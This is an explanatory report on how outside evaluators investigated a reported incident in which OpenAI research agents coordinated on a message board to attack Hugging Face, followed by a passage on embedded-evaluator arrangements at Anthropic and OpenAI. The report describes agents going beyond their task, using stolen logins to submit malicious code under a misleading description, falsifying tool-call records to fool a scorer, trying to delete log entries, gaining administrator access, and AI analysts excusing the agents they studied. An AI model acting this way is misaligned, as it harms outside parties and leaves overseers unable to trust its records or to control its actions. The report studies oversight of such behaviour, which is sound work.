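After the first visit, the reviewers submitted a draft in which they said they could not draw confident conclusions. On August 3 they asked OpenAI for broader data, but offered to proceed without it as long as they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything. In their second draft, on August 7, the reviewers therefore warned that the transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample, reached a similar result,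 and on August 12 invited the reviewers back to work with a fuller set.

This time, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to July 13 for the message board's address and handed over all 1,196 that contained it. This selection rule did not depend on anyone's opinion of which agents were important.

The reviewers corrected several misunderstandings as they saw more evidence. They first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a project, but later learned that it was part of the names of two agents. One of these agents had started the message board, and the other had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. After the second visit, the reviewers were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. During the third visit, they could trace most messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them reconstruct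 projects involving hundreds of agents.

They also found during the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If OpenAI had published the report after the planned two days, readers would not have learned that some of the records were unreliable.

Another weakness of the transcripts was that they gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The reviewers looked for places where a transcript happened to include the current time, such as in a website's response, and estimated the times in between. To check the method, they removed about 139,000 known times and tried to predict them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, in a stretch with few known times. OpenAI also supplied the exact times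 of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

Because the reviewers worked on site and finished the report elsewhere, without the transcripts, they could not check some details. They had lost track of which agent wrote one piece of reasoning that they quoted. They could not confirm whether another agent had gone through with an experiment likely to ruin its own task, and they no longer remembered some of the searches from their first visit. Working on site did prevent METR's own database from exposing these transcripts, as it had exposed other companies' model outputs in May.

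### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

An outside reviewer usually cannot tell what a developer has left out. In this case the message board provided a partial check, because every message on it had come from an agent. If the reviewers could not find the point in the transcripts where an agent wrote a given message, a transcript might be missing.

During the second visit, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random, excluding pieces of files. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers found the writers of only three, or 20 percent. Because the sample was so small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI then searched more carefully and found the writers of six of the 15, which shows that a failed search does not prove a transcript is missing. OpenAI also traced 25 percent of about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack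 to the 285 transcripts. It estimated the true figure at roughly 30 percent, allowing for messages that the search had missed.

The reviewers repeated the test on the fuller set with 100 new messages from July 7 to July 13. An AI analyst searched all the transcripts for each message and tried other methods if the first search failed.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
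| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

(The published breakdown of the middle group adds up to seven, which would bring the total to 101, so it probably counts one message twice.)

Most messages in the middle group pointed to gaps within a transcript. In three cases, the agent had posted the message after its transcript ended. In two, a technical reset had wiped part of the agent's record. From these results, Wijk and colleagues concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board, and that they captured a bit over 90% of that activity.

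Both estimates are reasonable, though a sample of 100 leaves some room for error. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 94.6 to nearly 100 percent for the 99 writers found, and about 86 to 97 percent for the 93 exact matches. The improvement since the second visit is far too large to be due to sampling error.

The test measures the share of messages, not the share of agents. An agent that posted 500 messages had a good chance of appearing in the sample, while one that posted a single message had almost none. The test therefore supports claims about most of the activity on the board, but gives much less support to a claim that no agent did some particular thing.

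It also covers only one message board, though agents sometimes communicated elsewhere, including on outside services. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages that passed through its software store. The reviewers found nothing to contradict this estimate, but they did not investigate it carefully.

Finally, the test assumes that the copy of the board was complete. By July 19, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held the messages. The reviewers saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and thought it unlikely that deletions had changed the copy much. OpenAI also supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and comparing them could not reveal anything missing from both. The reviewers relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, and saw no sign that this was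 false.

### Falsified records

A transcript is good evidence only if it records what happened. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent, agents had falsified one or more tool calls. These transcripts listed commands that had not run, or results that the commands had not produced.

The agents did this because they were mistaken about how ExploitGym was scored. They had found a way to work out the flags without breaking into the programs. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI used no such scorer, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag. Whenever the agents explained in their reasoning why they wanted to alter the transcripts, they aimed to fool this scorer, not a human investigator.

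All the falsified calls that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests of the technique. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead. Their count is probably too low, because the search missed some cases the reviewers already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the board. They also could not rule out more careful falsification, which would be designed to be hard to detect. They thought it unlikely because they would then have expected to find some cases of intermediate severity, but found none.

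The agents' written reasoning provided a partly independent check on the record of their actions. The agents wanted to change that record, but a separate search found no sign that they had tried to disguise their reasoning. An agent that had just falsified a result often described its success in the next few lines. A reviewer who saw only the tool calls would have missed this, so the case for giving reviewers the raw chain of thought is stronger when agents may have tampered with their logs.

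Agents also tried to delete earlier parts of their transcripts, but the reviewers saw no attempt succeed up to July 13. Their review did not cover the later period, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's infrastructure. This was unfortunate, because an agent with administrator permissions can change a company's logs much more easily than one working inside a test. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as critical to security.

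### Using AI to read the transcripts

The transcripts were also too long for people to read. Wijk and colleagues describe most of them as very long, often many millions of tokens. According to a note, OpenAI removed some quantitative detail, so any estimate of the reading time has to assume a length.

Reading 1,300 transcripts would take one person 65 years, working 2,000 hours a year. This assumes that the transcripts average 2 million tokens each, that a token is about 0.75 of an English word, and that the person reads 250 words per minute. The transcripts would then total 1.95 billion words and take 130,000 hours to read.

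| Assumed average length | Time for one person to read everything | Share that three people could read in six 10-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 65,000 hours | 0.28 percent |
| 2 million tokens | 130,000 hours | 0.14 percent |
| 5 million tokens | 325,000 hours | 0.06 percent |

Much of an agent's transcript is computer output that a reader would skip. But even someone who skipped 99 percent of the text would need 1,300 hours at the middle length, and the three reviewers had about 180 hours between them.

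They used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol instead. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens per minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. At that limit, the copies could in principle process 2.6 billion tokens, the total at the middle length, in six and a half minutes.

The reviewers ran 12 searches over the whole set, each for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents or trying to alert a human. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then summarized the top-rated passages and some random ones. The summaries came to well over a thousand pages, and the reviewers did not have time to read much of the analysis from some of the searches.

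The AI analysts made many errors. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues thought a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

More troublingly, the AI analysts tended to side with the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second AI analyst to look at the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too concerning, because other agents had approved the behavior.

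GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. The reviewers found no case of it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have caught one. They also worried that reading about agents working together might encourage the analysts to cooperate with those agents. Using a model from another company would not have removed the ordinary errors, but it would have made a shared bias less likely. To use one, OpenAI would have had to send its transcripts to a competitor or run a downloadable model on its own computers.

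The findings differ in how much they depend on these analysts. The finding about the message board's size is fairly secure, because the reviewers could count entries with ordinary software, and they read many messages themselves. The finding that many agents knew they were exceeding their task is also fairly secure, because the agents said so plainly in their reasoning.

The agents' motives are less certain. The reviewers concluded that most of the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas early news reports said that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The reviewers based this conclusion partly on an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the analysis was limited to one main motive per agent, that motive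 was the scorer for about 60 percent and the solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. The reviewers had no time to check these labels carefully, and they said the two motives were often hard to separate.

The weakest findings are about what the analysts did not find. In one search, the analysts found only rare and minor attempts to avoid being detected by people. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but a biased analyst could easily have overlooked or excused a few serious cases.

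### Who controlled the published report

OpenAI agreed at the start that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The reviewers' private report had more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The reviewers paraphrased other excerpts, using curly brackets to mark their own words and angle brackets where they were unsure of the meaning.

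A paraphrase is weaker evidence than the original. The agents wrote in a compressed style that was often hard to interpret, and someone who reads only the paraphrase can't judge whether the reviewers understood the original correctly. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model, how many agents it launched and how large their budgets were. The budgets would have helped outsiders estimate the cost of such an attack.

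Following METR's usual practice, the report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The reviewers and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction, so readers can often see where something is missing and roughly what kind of information it was.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is useful, but readers still can't tell which passages would otherwise have been more critical.

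OpenAI published its own account on the same day, drawing partly on the reviewers' work. The reviewers did not see this account in advance and were not allowed to check its claims, so they vouched only for their own report.

### Criticism and the reviewers' reply

One objection is that OpenAI had too much control over the inquiry. It chose the dates, agreed to the questions, supplied the data and could redact the results. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Some critics said a report produced on these terms should not count as independent.

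Another objection is that the review's scope left out the most important question, why the models behaved this way. Before the report came out, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted that METR had said explicitly that its review would be brief and would not look for root causes. But someone who hears only that outsiders investigated the incident could easily assume that they examined its causes and OpenAI's response.

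The reviewers reply mainly by pointing to what OpenAI did after the agreement. It invited them in while its own investigation was still under way, extended their time from two days to six, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Its staff answered their questions during an unusually busy period. The reviewers called the exercise an excellent precedent for outside investigations of this kind. Later that year, OpenAI admitted other outside assessors for longer periods.

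The outside report also had clear value to the public. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found it far more revealing than OpenAI's own report, which he complained mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the main questions unanswered. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers concluded that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

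The history of the drafts supports both sides. OpenAI supplied the data that turned an inconclusive report into a detailed one, and no term of the agreement seems to have required it to. But on August 3 it had chosen to go ahead without that data, and it changed its decision only after the reviewers described in their draft how much was missing. The freedom to describe gaps in the evidence may have been the reviewers' most useful power, since without the added data OpenAI would have had to publish alongside a report in which the reviewers called their evidence incomplete. A company less concerned about its reputation could have accepted the embarrassment and ended the inquiry without supplying the data.

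In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal gave OpenAI until the 24th to answer a letter about the incident, and Senator Josh Hawley asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, to answer 16 questions by October 1, according to midian182's TechSpot article *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on September 30.

### Comparison with METR's proposal

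METR published its own standard for such work on July 28, the day before the agreement, in a post titled *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. The table compares the inquiry with The Decoder's description of the proposal.

| | METR's proposal | Inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site over about two and a half weeks |
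| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers |
| Training data | Search it for similar incidents, and ideally retrain without parts of it | No access |
| Causes | Trace the behavior to particular training runs, if possible | Out of scope |
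| Planned fixes | Judge whether they address the causes | Out of scope |

The reviewers had close to the access the proposal calls for on records and interviews, but far less on models and training. Searching the training data could have shown whether OpenAI had rewarded agents for similar cheating before July. One OpenAI researcher told the reviewers that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the board. The reviewers could report this remark but not investigate it further.

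Retraining a model without some of its data, known as an ablation test, would give stronger evidence about causes. If the new model no longer joined other agents in cheating, the removed data probably contributed to the behavior. Companies have more reason to resist this test than any other part of the proposal, because retraining a large model is expensive and would reveal much more about a developer's methods than transcripts do.

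METR's proposal allowed for a narrower first investigation that would quickly give the public basic facts. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI fit that description well. It established what the agents did and much of what they wrote about it, but provided no outside assessment of whether OpenAI's changes would prevent a similar attack.

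## Employee-like access at Anthropic

For about a year, Anthropic shared confidential safety documents with METR. Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk from its models was low, and METR read a fuller version and published an opinion on it. Then, in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work inside the company with much deeper access. Three weeks later, METR published a large assessment of the company, but Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from it.

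### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The first opinion, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, came out on October 28, 2025. Anthropic had argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of a later model. Anthropic gave METR four internal items: the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of the company's thresholds for dangerous autonomy.

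METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of facts that it expected its conclusion to depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. It then followed up in writing and in calls with staff, asking how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, how far training might have distorted the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

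The exchange improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions in the public version of the report. METR considered their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between secrecy and transparency, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with the report. It checked on the public's behalf that the missing passages were what Anthropic said they were, and found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned the growth in computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1.

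Later reviews drew on different amounts of material:

| METR's review | Subject | Non-public material METR received |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal critique, test data, answers from staff |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials |
| May 2026 | Automated research, from the February risk report | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
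| October 2026 | Misalignment, from the August risk report | The internal version of the report |
| November 2026 | Automated research, from the August risk report | The private version of the report and extensive other data |

In the March review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It worried that the model might have recognized some alignment tests as tests, and it noted minor misbehavior that those tests had missed. METR's confidence came partly from evidence available to anyone, since the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

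The May review was more critical. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, and METR (2026) thought the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed it. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that METR had seen the passages missing from the public version, so it could rule out that they contained the missing support.

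Anthropic could veto publication of the October 2026 review of misalignment risk and redact any part of it, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. But a reviewer who knows the company can block the whole document has a reason to avoid conflict with it, and readers can't see what the reviewer left out.

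### The terms announced on October 15

Jurkovic and colleagues started before Anthropic announced its new terms and did not have the new level of access. Under those terms, six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that their access to Anthropic's systems was almost equal to that of the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the evaluators' conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive material.

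Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes giving evaluators access like an employee's. They can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the people who made them. This lets them also look for what the company left out of its documents, whereas a reviewer who sees only the documents mostly tests the case the company chose to make. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

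The right to publish was in dispute until shortly before the announcement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published two days before the new terms, cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals.

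Two of the protections under discussion would have hindered the reviews themselves. Having company employees observe the evaluators as they worked could discourage staff from speaking openly in interviews. Barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also make it harder to assess several companies together, as METR had done in its Frontier Risk Report.

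Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. The company named SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture among them, and it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). The promise of publication without a veto therefore applies to METR but not to every outside evaluator.

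Accenture's work includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Faculty, its specialist AI business, leads the project. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a client's fees and needs its approval to publish would struggle to report bad findings. METR avoids the first problem because Anthropic does not pay it.

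### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and the comparison describes the daily job well. US regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks, where they read internal records and question staff throughout the year. The examiners can notice problems as they develop, and they learn the business well enough to ask for the right documents.

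Unlike METR, bank examiners have legal power over a company that refuses to cooperate. Federal law lets them go through all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers, and the bank can't make the examiners leave. METR's position at Anthropic depends on the company's consent. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information during the acceleration assessment described below. METR can report that the company is taking a serious risk, but it can't make the company stop.

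METR can publish findings, subject to redaction, whereas most findings from US bank examinations are confidential and the public relies on the regulator to act on them. METR can't force changes, so its influence depends on what it can tell people who might act. Redaction is therefore a much bigger problem for METR than for a bank examiner, who can use a secret document to force a change without publishing it.

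SE Gyges also doubts that METR is as independent as the law requires auditors to be. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest, and METR works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job. Friendships matter more when outsiders can't check the evidence behind a finding, though they don't prove that the finding is wrong.

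### The acceleration assessment

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from using AI in the research. This matters for safety because a company that uses each model to build the next may move faster than anyone can assess the risks.

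The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with about 18 person-days on site for the OpenAI inquiry. Bot Mutiny reported that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used in training, headcount and AI usage. The access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to use Anthropic's unreleased models itself, so it relied on the scores Anthropic gave it.

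METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The acceleration is the score's yearly rise since October 2025 divided by its yearly rise during the earlier period.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
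|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 times also unsurprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. It accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, and the lowest estimates from them show hardly any acceleration.

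The estimate is also sensitive to the earlier rate. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Understating s₁ by about a quarter would alone turn a true 1.4 into a measured 1.9. However, scores from newer unreleased models, which outsiders could not have learned from public releases, made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

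METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and stressed that this was very uncertain. If Anthropic's speed has doubled and the causes simply add up, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher described trying far more ideas because AI had removed a day or two of programming from each, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

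In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it could be consistent with a doubling of overall speed. For example, if AI makes 55 percent of a project 12 times faster and the other 45 percent is waiting for training runs, the project takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half.

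One of the most useful findings came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

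METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

### How narrow the redactions were

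Both of METR's November documents open with a statement that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information". That is much broader than what "narrow redactions" ordinarily means. Nearly everything METR learned inside the company was non-public, so the right covered almost all of its new evidence. It did not cover METR's own judgments, and METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

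| | Could Anthropic block the findings? | What could it redact? |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 20 | Yes, by vetoing publication | Any part of the review |
| Terms announced October 15 | No | Narrow categories of sensitive material |
| Acceleration assessment, November 5 | No, METR controlled its conclusions | Any non-public information |

Anthropic's November right to redact is consistent with the terms announced in October only if "narrow" describes the kind of material Anthropic can remove (facts, not opinions) and not the amount, since Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Alternatively, an older agreement may have governed some or all of the work, because METR began the assessment nine weeks before the announcement and finished two weeks after it. A later report would be a better test of the new terms.

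The November assessment lost most of its best evidence, even though Anthropic had less power over it than over the October review, from which nothing was removed. This is probably because the October review was a fairly light reading of one document, while the November assessment was full of internal data. A reviewer with deeper access sees more confidential information, so the company has more to remove. Without changes to the rules on publication, employee-like access may improve METR's understanding far more than the public's.

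### What readers can infer from a redaction statement

METR's main remedy for this problem is a redaction statement. Under the approach to transparency it published on October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR can tell readers of these assessments whether the company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. The acceleration assessment also includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The table and notes in the text together describe every redaction that was important to METR's conclusions. Some descriptions had to be vague because clear ones would have revealed the redacted information.

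Redactions were easier to explain in earlier statements. When a reader asked what had been redacted from METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato said it was details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions. Readers could still follow the argument without those details, whereas the evidence missing in November was a large part of the argument.

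The effect is easier to see in Bayesian terms, where each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true:

final odds = starting odds × strength of public evidence × strength of redacted evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader initially considers a doubling and a 1.3-fold speedup equally likely. The published benchmarks favor the doubling by 2 to 1, and METR believes the redacted evidence favors it by a further 3 to 1, so METR's final odds are 6 to 1. The reader can check the first factor but has to rely on METR for the second. If the redacted evidence actually favors neither side, the correct odds are only 2 to 1.

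Readers learn from the redaction statement that the second factor exists and that METR gave it significant weight, so the company can't quietly remove the support for a finding and leave them thinking that the published evidence is all there was. But the statement can't show that METR's inference was sound. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. The assessment team was not unanimous about the main estimate either. Outsiders have good reason to want to see the evidence when people who have seen all of it disagree about its meaning.

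A redaction statement also covers only what the reviewer saw. If Anthropic had declined to provide a document, there would have been nothing to redact.

Readers can judge for themselves whether METR's conclusion of "about twice as fast" is reasonable, because the published benchmark analyses run from 1.1 to 2.9 times, close to the range that METR considered unsurprising. They have far less evidence for judging the claim that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

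Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face incident, had argued for a higher standard six weeks earlier. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because the science of these risks is too immature for anyone to rely on expert verdicts. Other scientists could then form their own views and tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the Hugging Face report about as well as its authors, but the acceleration assessment fell well short of that standard.

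### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help rival developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he called the details commercially sensitive and argued that competitors could use them to move faster, Brinsa reported.

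This reason is plausible because an explanation of why Anthropic's research sped up would probably include which uses of AI worked best, and a competitor could copy those. The public also has an interest in secrecy here. Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, and anyone who shares that aim should not want a report on dangerous acceleration to help other companies accelerate. Cotra notes that AI companies learn about one another's work mainly from public documents. Cotra counts this as a benefit of publishing evidence about safety, but it is a drawback of publishing evidence about faster research.

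The competitive reason for redaction is stronger for methods than for results. A description of a new way to automate experiments could save a rival months. A rival would learn much less from a chart showing that an internal measure rose faster after a given date, although the chart might reveal how far ahead Anthropic was. Readers can't tell how many of the redacted passages described methods and how many described results.

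Anthropic also had a commercial interest in protecting the same secrets, so its stated reason doesn't establish its motive. The best public evidence of good faith is that METR was able to report that Anthropic's private estimate of the speedup was less reassuring than its public one. A company using redactions mainly to protect its reputation would have wanted to remove that. However, the passages Anthropic did remove could still have included something more embarrassing.

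In 2025, METR examined Anthropic's reasons for the redactions and agreed with them. In November 2026, according to Brinsa, it recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

Two changes would protect most of what Anthropic says it wants to protect. First, the company could agree to release the redacted evidence after a fixed period, perhaps a year, since research methods lose their value to competitors as the field moves on. Outsiders could then check METR's reasoning, though too late to influence decisions about the models in question.

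The other is a second reader. Anthropic could show another evaluator the full assessment, under the same duty of confidentiality, and let that evaluator say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. METR did a similar job in 2025, when it checked the redactions in Anthropic's own report. It can't do the same for its own assessment, because the second reader would need to check METR's interpretation of the evidence.

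## Embedded assessors at OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of embedded assessors, reviewers who work inside a developer's offices and systems for weeks or months. The groups study different questions, use different records and work under different terms, so the program amounts to four separate pilots. By December 5, none had published results, and one was publicly disputing how much OpenAI would let it examine.

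### The four pilots

Apollo Research is an evaluation organization that studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team is looking for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. If all six work full time, the pilot will take about 100 person-weeks, compared with 28 for METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic.

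In a six-week pilot starting in early December, the nonprofit research lab Transluce is studying how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a more complete assessment should follow in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

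METR will first assess OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR will look for misaligned behavior, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The fourth group, Goodfire, specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

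| Assessor | Main question | Size and timing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months, in two stages | In the first stage, selected models, training data, test results, records of changes to training, and monitoring systems |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests work? | Six weeks from early December | Selected tests, many transcripts, raw chains of thought, safety documents, at least one internal-only model |
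| METR | Did a large training run produce misbehavior that OpenAI missed? | A first phase on one run, plus a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitors | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about its training? | A team of interpretability researchers, who will publish findings as they go | Model internals |

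The details of METR's and Goodfire's work come from OpenAI's announcement, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length (Mowshowitz, 2026). Within its narrow subject, METR has unusual freedom to set its own priorities for the chosen training run and to change its searches and experiments as it learns more.

Goodfire's pilot is the least like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. The pilot may still make the models safer, but it gives the public less of a check on OpenAI than a report written for outsiders would.

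### Apollo's case for access during development

A developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough.

Testing only the finished model can miss risks for three reasons. First, a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or poison the training of its successor long before its release. Second, much of the risk depends on the company. A model that occasionally misbehaves is more dangerous if the monitors cover only some of its uses or if staff ignore the alerts, and testing the model reveals neither problem. Third, models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

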